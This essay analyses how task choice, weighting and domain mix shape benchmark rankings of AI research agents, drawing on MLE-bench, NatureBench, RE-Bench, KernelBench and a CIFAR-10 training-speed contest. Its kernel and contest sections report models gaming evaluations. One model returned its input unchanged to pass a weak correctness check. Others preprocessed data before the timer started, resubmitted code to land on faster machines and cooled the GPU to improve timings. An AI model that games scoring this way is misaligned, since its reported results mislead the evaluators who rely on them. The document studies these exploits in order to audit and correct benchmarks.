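A mean allows strength in one domain to make up for weakness in another, which real research often doesn't. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and half the work becomes ten times faster while the other half doesn't change. The project now takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so it is only about 1.8 times faster, although the ordinary mean of the two speedups is 5.5. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

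In general, if a kind of work takes up a share w_d of the original time and becomes a_d times faster, the whole becomes 1 / Σ (w_d / a_d) times faster. This is a weighted harmonic mean of the speedups, and the work that speeds up least dominates it. The geometric mean that Dehghani and colleagues mention falls between the harmonic and arithmetic means, at 3.2 in this example.

The bottleneck calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. If experiments become faster to run, researchers may run many more of them and spend less time deciding which to run. The true speedup could then be higher than 1.8, depending on how well extra experiments can replace the slower work.

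Dehghani and colleagues have the opposite worry about averages. They argue that even an ordinary mean favours models that do fairly well at everything, since one bad result can pull down the average of a model that is excellent at the task a user cares about. The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone choosing an agent to write GPU kernels needs only its kernel score, but someone estimating whether agents could take over a whole research project needs to know where they are weakest. Judged by their weakest domain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 tie on DeltaML-Bench with ARG, since both score 17.9% on graphs and molecules.

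### Tasks as voters

Researchers noticed the problem of task selection well before research-agent suites existed. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the rankings of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. The combinations produced six different winners, and most also differed on the order of the top three.

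The domain of the tasks can also change which model ranks best. VTAB is a suite of 19 vision tasks in three groups: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and scenes that test understanding of position and depth. Among 32 models, the best one was not the same for all three groups.

Some of the VTAB tasks use the same images, which gives those images extra weight. Research-agent suites have this problem too. In DeltaML-Bench, three tasks use Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and three use the same record of electrical transformer readings. Four of the five molecular tasks in AIRS-Bench come from one dataset, so an agent that finds a good approach to that dataset could benefit on all four.

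Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. This lets them apply Arrow's theorem, a result from the 1950s about voting systems. Suppose a benchmark combines only rankings, has at least three tasks and three models, and must work for every possible set of rankings. It can't then meet all of these conditions:

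- No single task decides the overall order.
- If every task ranks A above B, so does the benchmark.
- Adding another model never changes the order of A and B.

Benchmarks that rank models by their share of head-to-head wins break the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, models A and B are tied over nine tasks. Model C is then added, and it loses to A on all nine tasks but to B on only six. This moves A ahead of B, although their results against each other have not changed.

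Arrow's theorem doesn't cover benchmarks that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt tested seven of those experimentally. They simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their order, which affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most.

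The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are fairly similar, scored 0.13 on a scale of disagreement from 0 to 1, and the noise could move a model by at most a third of the length of the ranking. OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common sense, scored 0.82, and a model could move by 86% of the ranking's length. These are worst cases found by a search algorithm, so ordinary choices by a benchmark's makers would usually change the ranking less. A suite that combines kernels, tables and replication is nevertheless likely to be more like OpenLLM than SuperGLUE.

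Later work supports the link with disagreement between tasks. *ReLE* (2026) ranks 304 models under several sets of weights and finds large changes in position. It accepts that some change is mathematically inevitable, but argues that rankings should be stable when one underlying ability drives the scores on all the tasks. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases in which Arrow's problem doesn't arise, such as when the models can be placed in a single order along which each metric's ranking has one peak and falls on either side.

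*BenchScope* (2026) finds that the choice of tests affects rankings more than the weights given to them. Dropping one of six tests, which largely duplicated another, barely changed the overall order of more than 4,500 models, but the leader, which had placed 441st in mathematics, fell to fourth.

Some rankings change little when the weights change. In *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving NFTs (a kind of digital token), the top three of 15 models stay the same under three sets of weights, and the largest change is a drop from fourth to sixth. *BankerToolBench* (2026) varies the weights of its grading criteria for investment-banking work and finds the ranking "fairly stable". Each suite covers a single field, so its tasks probably require similar abilities. These results are weaker evidence about suites that span several kinds of research.

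If the full set of tasks is too expensive to run, curators can choose a subset that ranks models in the same order. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats this choice as a problem for an algorithm. Lupidi and colleagues did something similar when they cut AIRS-Bench from about 100 tasks to 20. They searched for a subset that matched the full set in its mix of categories and in the agents' average scores and ranking. No agent's average changed by more than 0.02. However, they tested only 14 agents, and a new agent with different strengths could score quite differently on the tasks they left out.

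## Scores by domain within a single benchmark

A single benchmark is the best place to measure how much scores differ between domains, because the agent, time limit and grading rules stay the same from task to task. A gap between two groups of tasks must then come from the tasks or from chance. Comparing an MLE-bench score with a PaperBench score is much less informative, because the time limit and scoring differ as well as the kind of work.

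A suite's vision tasks may also be harder, newer or slower to train on than its tabular tasks, because domains aren't assigned to tasks at random. A score gap between the two shows that the domain mix affects that suite's headline score, as it does on DeltaML-Bench, but it doesn't show that agents have difficulty with images themselves.

### MLE-bench in 2024

Chan and colleagues broke their results down by complexity and by category. The table gives the percentage of each model's attempts that won a medal. All four models ran with the AIDE scaffold, one A10 GPU and 24 hours.

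| Model | All 75 | Low | Medium | High | Tabular | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.0 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 3.2 |

The low tier holds 29% of the competitions but accounted for about 60% of o1-preview's medals. Reporting only that tier, known as MLE-bench Lite, would have doubled o1-preview's score and nearly tripled Llama's.

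o1-preview did no worse on the high tier than on the medium one, and the small difference is within the margin of error. The tiers reflect an engineer's working time, but a medal also depends on how good the other entrants were.

Scores varied even more by category. o1-preview won medals in 60.0% of its attempts at image regression (predicting a number from a picture), 45.7% at turning one sequence of text into another, and 11.7% at text classification. It won none in eight of the 19 categories, including image segmentation (outlining the objects in a picture), object detection and forecasting. Image tasks appear at both ends of this range, so "vision" is too broad a label to predict a score.

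A suite of only tabular competitions would have hidden most of the difference between the models. Llama's overall score was less than a fifth of o1-preview's, but the two scored almost the same on tabular competitions, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nominally first. Image classification separated the models about as well as the full suite did. The choice of scaffold also mattered less on tabular competitions. GPT-4o scored 20.0% there with OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, and 18.8% with AIDE, although it won about twice as many medals overall with AIDE.

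One possible explanation is that all four models could use a standard method that works in a few tabular competitions, while the others were too hard for all of them. The published margins of error suggest that the category has about eight competitions. An agent that won a medal every time in one competition, half the time in another and never in the rest would score 19%.

Reliability may also have contributed. Across the whole suite, 83% of o1-preview's attempts produced a valid submission, compared with 27% of Llama's. o1-preview won medals more than five times as often as Llama across all attempts, but only about twice as often among valid submissions. If tabular tasks need simpler code and less memory, the weaker models would have crashed less often on them.

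The tie between o1-preview and Llama on tables could also be partly luck. Their standard errors are 3.3 and 6.1 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 15 points, as large as the gap on the full suite. The comparison with GPT-4o is more precise because Chan and colleagues ran that model many more times. o1-preview led GPT-4o by 8.2 points overall and by 0.1 points on tables, plus or minus about 8. The gap on tables was probably smaller than the overall gap, but the evidence is inconclusive.

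### Difficulty, age and memorised solutions

The range from 60% to 0% is weak evidence about subjects because the categories differ in several other ways, most obviously in difficulty. The two text-to-text contests, which involve writing out text as a person would read it aloud, are both in the low tier. None of the low-tier contests involves segmentation or object detection.

The categories are also very small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16.7% on image regression, with a standard error of the same size, which fits one medal in six attempts. At three attempts per competition, the category has only two competitions, and o1-preview's 60% is based on those two.

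A contest's age also matters. Chan and colleagues found that models won medals in contests held between 2013 and 2022 but struggled with later ones, which were often more challenging. Two of the four audio contests date from 2013. An agent entering one of these can use a decade of newer methods that the original competitors lacked, which may explain part of o1-preview's fairly good score of 24.5% on audio classification.

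Medals are also easier to win in subjects that attract few entrants, whatever the agents' abilities, because Kaggle awards them to a larger share of entrants in small contests.

Older competitions have also had more time to accumulate public solutions, which a model may have seen in training. To test GPT-4o for this, Chan and colleagues measured how well its base model predicted the text of each competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts, which usually explain winning methods. GPT-4o did not do better on competitions whose text was more predictable. They also rewrote all 75 task descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. The medal rate was 8.4% with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

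These tests make memorisation an unlikely explanation for GPT-4o's overall score, but they don't rule it out for a particular category. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that the same holds for later models.

### The same competitions in 2026

Agents now win medals in most MLE-bench competitions. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 agents by complexity tier. The table shows four of them, with the original 2024 result for o1-preview in the first row.

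| Scaffold | Model | Hours | Low | Medium | High | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| FM Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 62.1 | 36.8 | 33.3 | 43.6 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 75.8 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 56.4 |
| AIBuildAI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 46.7 | 63.1 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 46.7 | 65.3 |

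MLEvolve ran for half the usual time, but on an H200, a far more powerful GPU than the A10 that Chan and colleagues used. It explores several lines of solutions, each of which can draw on the others, and keeps a searchable record of what has worked. The agent in *ScienceFlow* scored higher overall, at 70.2%.

The gap between the low and medium tiers has narrowed from 25.5 points to 16.3, while the gap between low and high has widened from 24.3 points to 33.6. Percentage points can mislead here because a score near zero can't drop much lower. A better measure is the odds, meaning the number of attempts that win a medal for each one that doesn't. In 2024, o1-preview's odds were 0.52 in the low tier and 0.11 in the high tier, a ratio of 4.7. MLEvolve's are 4.08 and 0.88, which is also a ratio of 4.7. Between the low and medium tiers, the ratio fell from 5.4 to 2.3. By this measure, agents have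 caught up considerably on medium competitions but not at all on the hardest ones.

Reporting only the Lite competitions still inflates an agent's score. It would raise MLEvolve's score by 15 points, compared with 17 points for o1-preview in 2024. But MLEvolve's score would rise by less than a quarter, while o1-preview's would have doubled.

The choice of tier also affects how fast progress seems. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced FM Agent in October 2025. The agent's overall score is roughly midway between the 2024 and 2026 scores. From FM Agent to MLEvolve, the medal rate rose by 18 points in the low tier, 27 in the medium tier and 13 in the high tier. Medium competitions make up half the suite but accounted for more than 60% of the overall improvement.

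The 13-point gain in the high tier is a difference of two contests out of 15. FM Agent won medals in five contests in each of its three runs, and MLEvolve won medals in seven in each run. AIBuildAI, with a different model, also won seven every time.

These results don't isolate the effect of better models, because the scaffolds and sometimes the hardware changed as well. MLEvolve also starts with a list of models suited to each type of task, compiled from open-source code and competition sites. When Du and colleagues removed the list in a test on nine competitions, the medal rate fell from 66.7% to 44.4%, or from six medals to four. If the list is better for some types of task than for others, the scaffold would cause part of a gap between domains.

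Du and colleagues compared four models on eight competitions covering images, text and audio, but didn't break down the full suite by subject. They concluded that the models have clearly different strengths, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro best on images, GPT-5.5 on text and Kimi-K2.6 on audio.

When a subject has only two or three tasks, a single task can decide how the models rank. On one of the two audio tasks, detecting whale calls, all four models scored between 0.993 and 0.995, where 1 is perfect, so the audio ranking depends mostly on the other task. On text, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the four at identifying authors and the worst at predicting which online requests for free pizza succeed. If the pizza task were classified as multimodal, as it is in Jia and colleagues' list, most of Gemini's apparent weakness in text would disappear.

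### Six scientific domains in NatureBench

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger comparison by subject. Its 90 tasks are drawn from papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. Each task gives the agent the paper's data and problem but not its method. The agent has four hours, at most one GPU and no web search, and it can submit repeatedly to a grader that returns exact scores. In every task the agent tries to improve a score, so the form of the work stays fairly constant across subjects.

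Wang and colleagues count a result as a match if it is at least as good as the paper's, and as a clear improvement if it is more than 10% better. The second column of figures below is the median match rate of ten agents. The task counts are derived from the published percentages.

| Domain | Tasks | Median match rate | Matched by Claude Opus 4.7 | Clearly improved by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
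| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% | 3 | 0 |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% | 9 | 2 |
| Cellular omics (molecular measurements of cells) | 31 | 35.5% | 17 | 7 |
| Physical modelling | 13 | 26.9% | 6 | 4 |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% | 5 | 2 |
| Biomedical modelling | 14 | 17.9% | 3 | 1 |

Largely the same domains were hardest for all ten agents. The order of difficulty for each agent had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 1.00 with the order for the group. Wang and colleagues conclude that the differences between domains are mostly shared by all the agents.

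This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. With only six domains, two unrelated orderings would reach a correlation of 0.71 about once in 15 tries, and each agent's own scores helped determine the group ordering it was compared with. More importantly, all ten agents attempted the same 90 tasks. If the biomedical papers happened to have unusually strong results, every agent would score poorly on biomedical modelling, and a different set of biomedical papers might change the order for all of them.

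In relational reasoning, ten of the 12 models that Wang and colleagues tested matched exactly three of the five tasks. They include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched 26.7% of the whole suite, and Claude Opus 4.7, which matched 47.8%. As with tables in MLE-bench, a suite built from this domain alone would have given the two models the same score.

Relational reasoning is also the easiest domain by one measure and the hardest by the other. No model clearly improved on any of the domain's five published results, whereas Opus 4.7 did so on four of the 13 physical-modelling tasks. This may be partly because the 10% threshold can't be reached when a paper's accuracy is already very high.

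Most of the gradient disappears for Opus 4.7, the strongest agent. Its match rate was between 45% and 60% in five of the domains and 21% in biomedical modelling. The models were also weak in different domains. GPT-5.5 matched five biomedical tasks and two molecular-design tasks, while Opus 4.7 matched three biomedical tasks and five molecular-design tasks.

These differences hardly affect the headline score. If all six domains had equal weight, Opus 4.7's match rate would be 47.4%, compared with 47.8% when each task counts equally. The top three models would keep their places, and Claude Opus 4.6 would overtake Gemini 3.5 Flash for fourth. A suite's average can stay stable despite large gaps between domains, as long as nobody removes or greatly expands a domain.

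Some of the difficulty probably has little to do with scientific knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the published result on 33 tasks when it chose its own method, but came within 5% of it on only 30 when Wang and colleagues gave it the paper and told it to follow the paper's method. They attribute the failures partly to the limits on time and hardware. A domain could therefore score badly because its methods need more time or hardware to train than the benchmark allows.

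In 45.5% of successful runs, the agents recast the scientific problem as ordinary prediction from labelled examples. This approach suits tasks like classifying cells better than tasks like generating new molecules, so the ranking of domains may partly reflect the kind of output each field's tasks require.

### Papers in 13 fields

The ranking of domains by score differed between the agents in ResearchArena. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three agents the name of a computer science field and had them choose a question, run experiments and write a paper. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 fields. The three agents then reviewed every paper, along with its code and logs, and scored it from 0 to 10.

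Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had its highest average scores in probabilistic methods (5.32) and computer vision (5.10). Its lowest averages, about 3.78, were in privacy and in supervised representation learning, which trains models to encode data usefully. Codex, running GPT-5.4, had its highest average, 4.89, in supervised representation learning. Kimi Code, running Kimi K2.5, had its lowest average, 2.44, in generative models.

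The agents may have different strengths, but the data are too limited to show it. Each agent's average in a field comes from nine reviews of three papers, and reviewers could give only even scores. If one reviewer had raised one paper from 4 to 6, that average would have risen by 0.22. Codex's highest and lowest averages across the 13 fields differed by 0.69, or about three such changes. The agents also picked their own questions, so two agents in the same field did not have the same task. ResearchArena therefore controls less for differences in task than MLE-bench or NatureBench does.

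Zhang and colleagues also grouped the fields by hardware, which gives larger samples. Five fields, including operating systems and compilers, needed only CPUs, and the other eight needed a GPU. All three agents scored higher in the CPU fields, by 0.26 points for Claude Code, 0.03 for Codex and 0.50 for Kimi Code. But when an automated reviewer was given only the finished papers, Codex scored 0.61 points higher in the GPU fields and Kimi Code 0.20 points higher.

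The order of the two groups therefore depends on what the grader can see. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers in fields such as vision look more polished, but their experiments are harder to carry out correctly. By their count, 56% of the papers in GPU fields had too few experiments to support their conclusions, compared with 40% in the others. Codex's average score in the GPU fields fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when they reran it on faster hardware (H100s).

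### How many tasks a domain needs

Running an agent more times on the same tasks cannot make up for having too few tasks. Many attempts at two image-regression contests give a precise estimate of performance on those two, but very little information about a third. A fairer test of a gap between groups of tasks treats each task as a single observation.

The 2024 difference between o1-preview's scores on MLE-bench's low and medium tiers passes this test, at 25.5 points with a standard error of at most about 11. The 2026 difference of 16.3 points is too small to pass on its own, although all 12 agents in Du and colleagues' comparison did better in the low tier. MLEvolve's 33.6-point gap between the low and high tiers does pass. These gaps are in difficulty and hold across many subjects.

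The evidence for gaps between subjects is weaker. In NatureBench, the agents typically matched about 38% of the tasks in the three easier domains and 21% in the three harder ones. The 17-point difference has a 95% range from about −1 to 36, and Wang and colleagues divided the domains into these groups after seeing the results. Biomedical modelling is the domain most likely to be a real weakness. Opus 4.7 matched 21% of its tasks and 53% of the others, and it was the lowest-scoring domain for eight of the 12 models. But picking out the worst of six domains makes it look more unusual than it is.

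A proper comparison would need far more tasks. If agents' true success rates were 50% in one domain and 30% in another, a suite of pass-or-fail tasks would need about 93 tasks in each domain to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NatureBench has fewer than 93 tasks in total. *ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, spreads 40 tasks over ten scientific fields, so each task typically carries about a quarter of the weight in its field's average.

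## Optimization tasks and comparisons with human experts

Agents have achieved many of their best results on tasks where they improve a number they can measure themselves, such as a kernel's running time, the length of a training run or a model's error.

### Why measurable tasks suit agents

Feedback on these tasks comes quickly. In a contest to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one training run takes about two seconds. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents trained small language models to behave better, and each attempt took about 30 minutes. An agent therefore loses little time on a bad idea and finds out that it failed before building on it.

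Repeated runs are also cheap. Chen and colleagues put model fees at about $4 an hour per agent, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. They ran five agents at once for up to 48 hours, so the fees came to about $960 at most, excluding GPU costs. One researcher would cost $1,200 for an eight-hour day.

Making many quick attempts helps an agent only if it can pick out the best one, and a metric lets it do that. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a real improvement, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one. An agent whose ideas are usually poor can therefore still succeed by measuring each result. Without a metric, it would have to use its own judgement to recognise the good idea.

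Picking the best of many attempts also rewards luck. If 150 methods are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring method will look about 5 points better than it is. A benchmark that records only the best score includes this bias, which retesting the winner on fresh data would remove.

Finally, on these tasks the agent can decide when to stop by comparing its score with a target, or it can keep going until time runs out. This matters because agents often quit early, as some did on MLE-bench. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) warns that when agents end their own runs, a curve of score against time reflects persistence as well as progress. It describes three selected runs from earlier work in which pushing agents to continue after they had declared the task complete raised their scores by 7–25%.

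Some evidence suggests that agents do worse without these advantages. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when graders judged the work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it, so some of their apparent ability comes from the way a task is graded.

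### People and agents on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, with its seven language-model and coding environments, is the best-known comparison between agents and human experts. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, when the benchmark launched in 2024, the best AI systems scored four times as high as the experts with two hours to work, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems with 32 hours. Agents already matched experts on some tasks, such as writing kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and finished sooner.

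The time limit therefore determined whether agents were far ahead of human experts or far behind them. One plausible explanation is that agents made the easy improvements almost at once and then stalled, while the experts spent the first hours understanding the code and kept improving their solutions afterwards. A benchmark with a short time limit would measure only the part of the work that agents did best.

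An agent's score also depends on how it divides its time. It could spend eight hours on one run, or on four two-hour runs with only the best one counting. According to *Long-Horizon Scaling*, the best number of attempts on RE-Bench depends on the agent. Restarting helps most when some attempts succeed quickly and others get stuck for a very long time. A person can't restart in the same way, because they remember what they learned in the first attempt, so giving humans and agents the same number of hours doesn't give them the same conditions.

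Newer models do far better. In Stanford AIMS Lab's table of METR's runs, o1-preview met METR's passing threshold in 1% of runs, the newer of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. The human comparison used scores rather than pass rates, so these results don't show how Opus 4.6 would compare with an expert who had 32 hours.

### Leaving out one environment

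With only seven environments, one of them could in principle decide the ranking. Suppose model A's average pass rate over n equally weighted tasks is higher than model B's by a gap g. Removing one task puts B ahead only if A led on that task by more than n × g. Pass rates run from 0 to 1, so removing one task cannot put B ahead if g is larger than 1/n, which is 14.3 percentage points for seven tasks.

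If every environment counts equally, the top two places in the Stanford table are secure. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 35 points, and Opus 4.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 17. Third place is much less secure. Sonnet 4.5, at 45.2%, leads Grok 4 by one point, and removing a single environment could also put GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 ahead of it.

METR (2026) published the top two models' success rates on individual tasks. METR's current suite has five RE-Bench tasks, and its table lists the four that Opus 4.5 sometimes failed, so Opus 4.5 passed the fifth every time. Opus 4.6 probably did too. Its 97.4% in the Stanford table matches 38 passes in 39 runs, and its 86% on one of METR's tasks matches six passes in seven, so a single failure on that task would explain both figures.

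| Environment | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5's average without it | Opus 4.6's average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot | 0% | 100% | 50% | 96% |
| Help GPT-3.5 solve problems in Rust | 25% | 100% | 44% | 96% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% | 44% | 100% |
| Fix embedding | 50% | 100% | 38% | 96% |
| Fifth environment | 100% | 100% (inferred) | 25% | 96% |
| **All five** | 40% | 97% | | |

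Opus 4.6 stays ahead whichever environment is left out, and would stay ahead even if it had failed the fifth environment every time. Its lead ranges from 46 to 71 points. Opus 4.5's average is far less stable, since it can be 25% or 50% depending on which environment is left out. That average also differs from the 62% in the Stanford table, probably because the two sources pool different runs or environments.

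The pass rate rose most on the chatbot task, from 0% to 100%. According to METR's description, the agent has to fine-tune the smallest GPT-2 model, and another language model judges the chatbot's answers. In the Rust task, the agent writes prompts and a scaffold for GPT-3.5, an old model, to solve programming problems. The official solution solves 13% of them.

These few tasks also had a large effect on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes using its full suite of about 230 tasks, but at 7 hours 11 minutes without the 34 public ones. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five RE-Bench tasks. For most other models, removing the public tasks changed the estimate by only 5–10%.

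METR's explanation is that RE-Bench tests optimization, at which Opus 4.6 seems particularly good, and that a handful of tasks can move the estimate a lot. Strength in one type of task can therefore add hours to a figure that many readers take as a measure of general ability. Training on the public tasks could also explain the result, but Anthropic told METR that Opus 4.6 had not trained on them.

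The choice of tasks can also change the apparent pace of progress. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) attributes most of the changes in individual models' estimates to the new tasks and random noise. The two doubling times come from slightly different sets of models, and their uncertainty ranges overlap.

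### GPU kernels

A kernel's speedup is the time a reference program takes divided by the time the new kernel takes. A speedup of 2 means the new kernel is twice as fast, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The reference is often PyTorch, the standard software library for building neural networks. The grader must also check that the two programs give the same output, because a program can run fast by skipping the work.

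KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 such problems, ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that KernelBench's correctness check and reference times had both become too lenient.

The correctness check was weak because all the test inputs were between 0 and 1. One problem asks for a faster version of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. This output was correct because the test contained no negative numbers, and the recorded speedup was 374-fold. The benchmark result for 100 problems is a geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups and takes the hundredth root, so this one kernel would raise it by 6%. Zhang and colleagues added tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers,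 and disqualified any kernel that failed one.

KernelBench's reference times were too slow because it left off a PyTorch setting. Recent Nvidia GPUs have special hardware for multiplying matrices, and one line of code makes PyTorch use it, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Suppose an operation takes PyTorch 3 milliseconds without this setting and 1.5 with it. A new kernel that takes 2 milliseconds would have a speedup of 1.5 against the slow version but only 0.75 against the fast one. The setting made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems.

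With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. On single operations, the new tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer reference lowered it further to 0.90. On chains of operations, nearly all of the drop came from the fairer reference. The table gives the corrected speedups, measured on an Nvidia H200.

| Model | Single operations | Chains of operations | Whole networks |
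|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

No model beats PyTorch on average in any group. The top two models keep their places in every group, but the order below them depends on the type of problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is third and Gemini 3 Flash is last on single operations, and they swap places on chains. The mix of problems therefore affects the ranking even in a suite made up entirely of kernels.

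These averages understate how useful the kernels could be. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems, and a user could keep PyTorch for the rest. But 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch, which could rule them out in practice. The averages also leave out problems that a model failed to solve. Claude Opus 4.8 looks faster than Opus 4.7 on single operations, but it solved only 75% of them, compared with 95% for Opus 4.7, so the two averages cover different problems.

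More importantly, the models were not tested as agents. Each model wrote five kernels from one prompt, without being able to run or time them and try again, and the fastest correct one counted. An agent with a timer and several hours might do much better, so these results are weak evidence of what research agents can do with kernels. They are better evidence about the benchmark, because an agent optimising against a lenient reference would benefit from the same flaws.

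Writing a kernel that works at all can also be difficult. On *KernelBenchX* (2026), the most reliable of five methods produced correct kernels for only 30.7% of the problems. Another method's kernels compiled into runnable programs 64.2% of the time but were correct only 10.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the problems in KernelBench. Because the problems and methods both differ, the gap is little evidence about GPT-5.5 itself, but it does show that "kernel tasks" can vary greatly in difficulty.

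SOL-ExecBench, a benchmark described in *FastKernels* (2026), avoids arguments over the reference program by comparing each kernel's time with the fastest the chip could theoretically achieve. That limit stays fixed as new releases make PyTorch faster. *FastKernels* also notes that KernelBench draws on old network designs such as AlexNet, so a high score may be weak evidence of skill at writing the kernels that companies need now.

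There are many kernel benchmark suites. *D2K-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn experts' designs into efficient kernels, cites at least four other kernel suites from the same year. Domains where a program can easily grade the work attract more benchmarks, whatever their share of actual research.

### Training-speed contests

Entrants in the CIFAR-10 contest compete to train a network that classifies 94% of the test photographs correctly in the shortest time on one Nvidia A100 GPU. People had competed at this for some time, and the record stood at 1.98 seconds. The best earlier public solution took 2.59 seconds. In July 2026, evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access.

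Only Fable beat the record. It reached 94% in 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, by training on shrunken pictures before moving to full-size ones. This makes the early steps much faster, which more than makes up for the few extra steps the network needs. Four of Fable's five runs found some version of this idea. The technique was already standard in contests that use ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but nobody had published it for the CIFAR-10 contest. Much human research also applies known techniques to new problems.

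Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record, so the evaluators started them from the 2.59-second solution. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, and most of the rest from adjusting settings such as the learning rate. The evaluators had lengthened the original schedule to make it reliably reach 94%, so some of the gain from shortening it only removed time they had added. Both models considered training on smaller images, but neither tried it. Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that an existing solution already did so.

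All three models also exploited the scoring, and Fable did it most persistently. Its submissions used several tricks:

- It prepared the training pictures before the clock started. This would have cut its best time to 1.766 seconds.
- It resubmitted the same code in the hope of landing on a faster machine, which could bring the time down to 1.726.
- It had the GPU rest for 60 seconds before the timed part, because a cool chip runs slightly faster. This saved about 9 milliseconds.

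Without an audit, the contest would have misrepresented all three models. The test software recorded similar improvements of 22.0% for Fable, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT-5.5, although only Fable started from the record and only Fable had a new idea. The evaluators arrived at Fable's real improvement of 7.6% by separating the exploits from the real gains and rerunning its best solution 200 times.

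The starting point also mattered because starting from a basic program would have tested which solution each model remembered. In early trials that began this way, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 reproduced the whole 2.59-second solution from memory, and Fable reproduced the record-holding one.

The task has no natural end, which may have encouraged the exploits. Fable often turned to them after it had declared its work complete and the scaffold had told it to keep going. In one run, it then spent about 60 rounds trying to get a faster machine. Persistence raises scores on optimization tasks, but an agent that runs out of real improvements may start looking for ways to raise its score without improving its solution.

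### Alignment research on ten measurable failures

Chen and colleagues applied the same format to a very different subject, alignment failures, which are ways a language model can behave badly, such as deceiving people or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. For each of the ten failures they chose, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model.

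Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed methods, wrote the training code and sent the trained models to a separate program for scoring. A shared forum let them build on one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score is the share of the remaining gap that a method closes:

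(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

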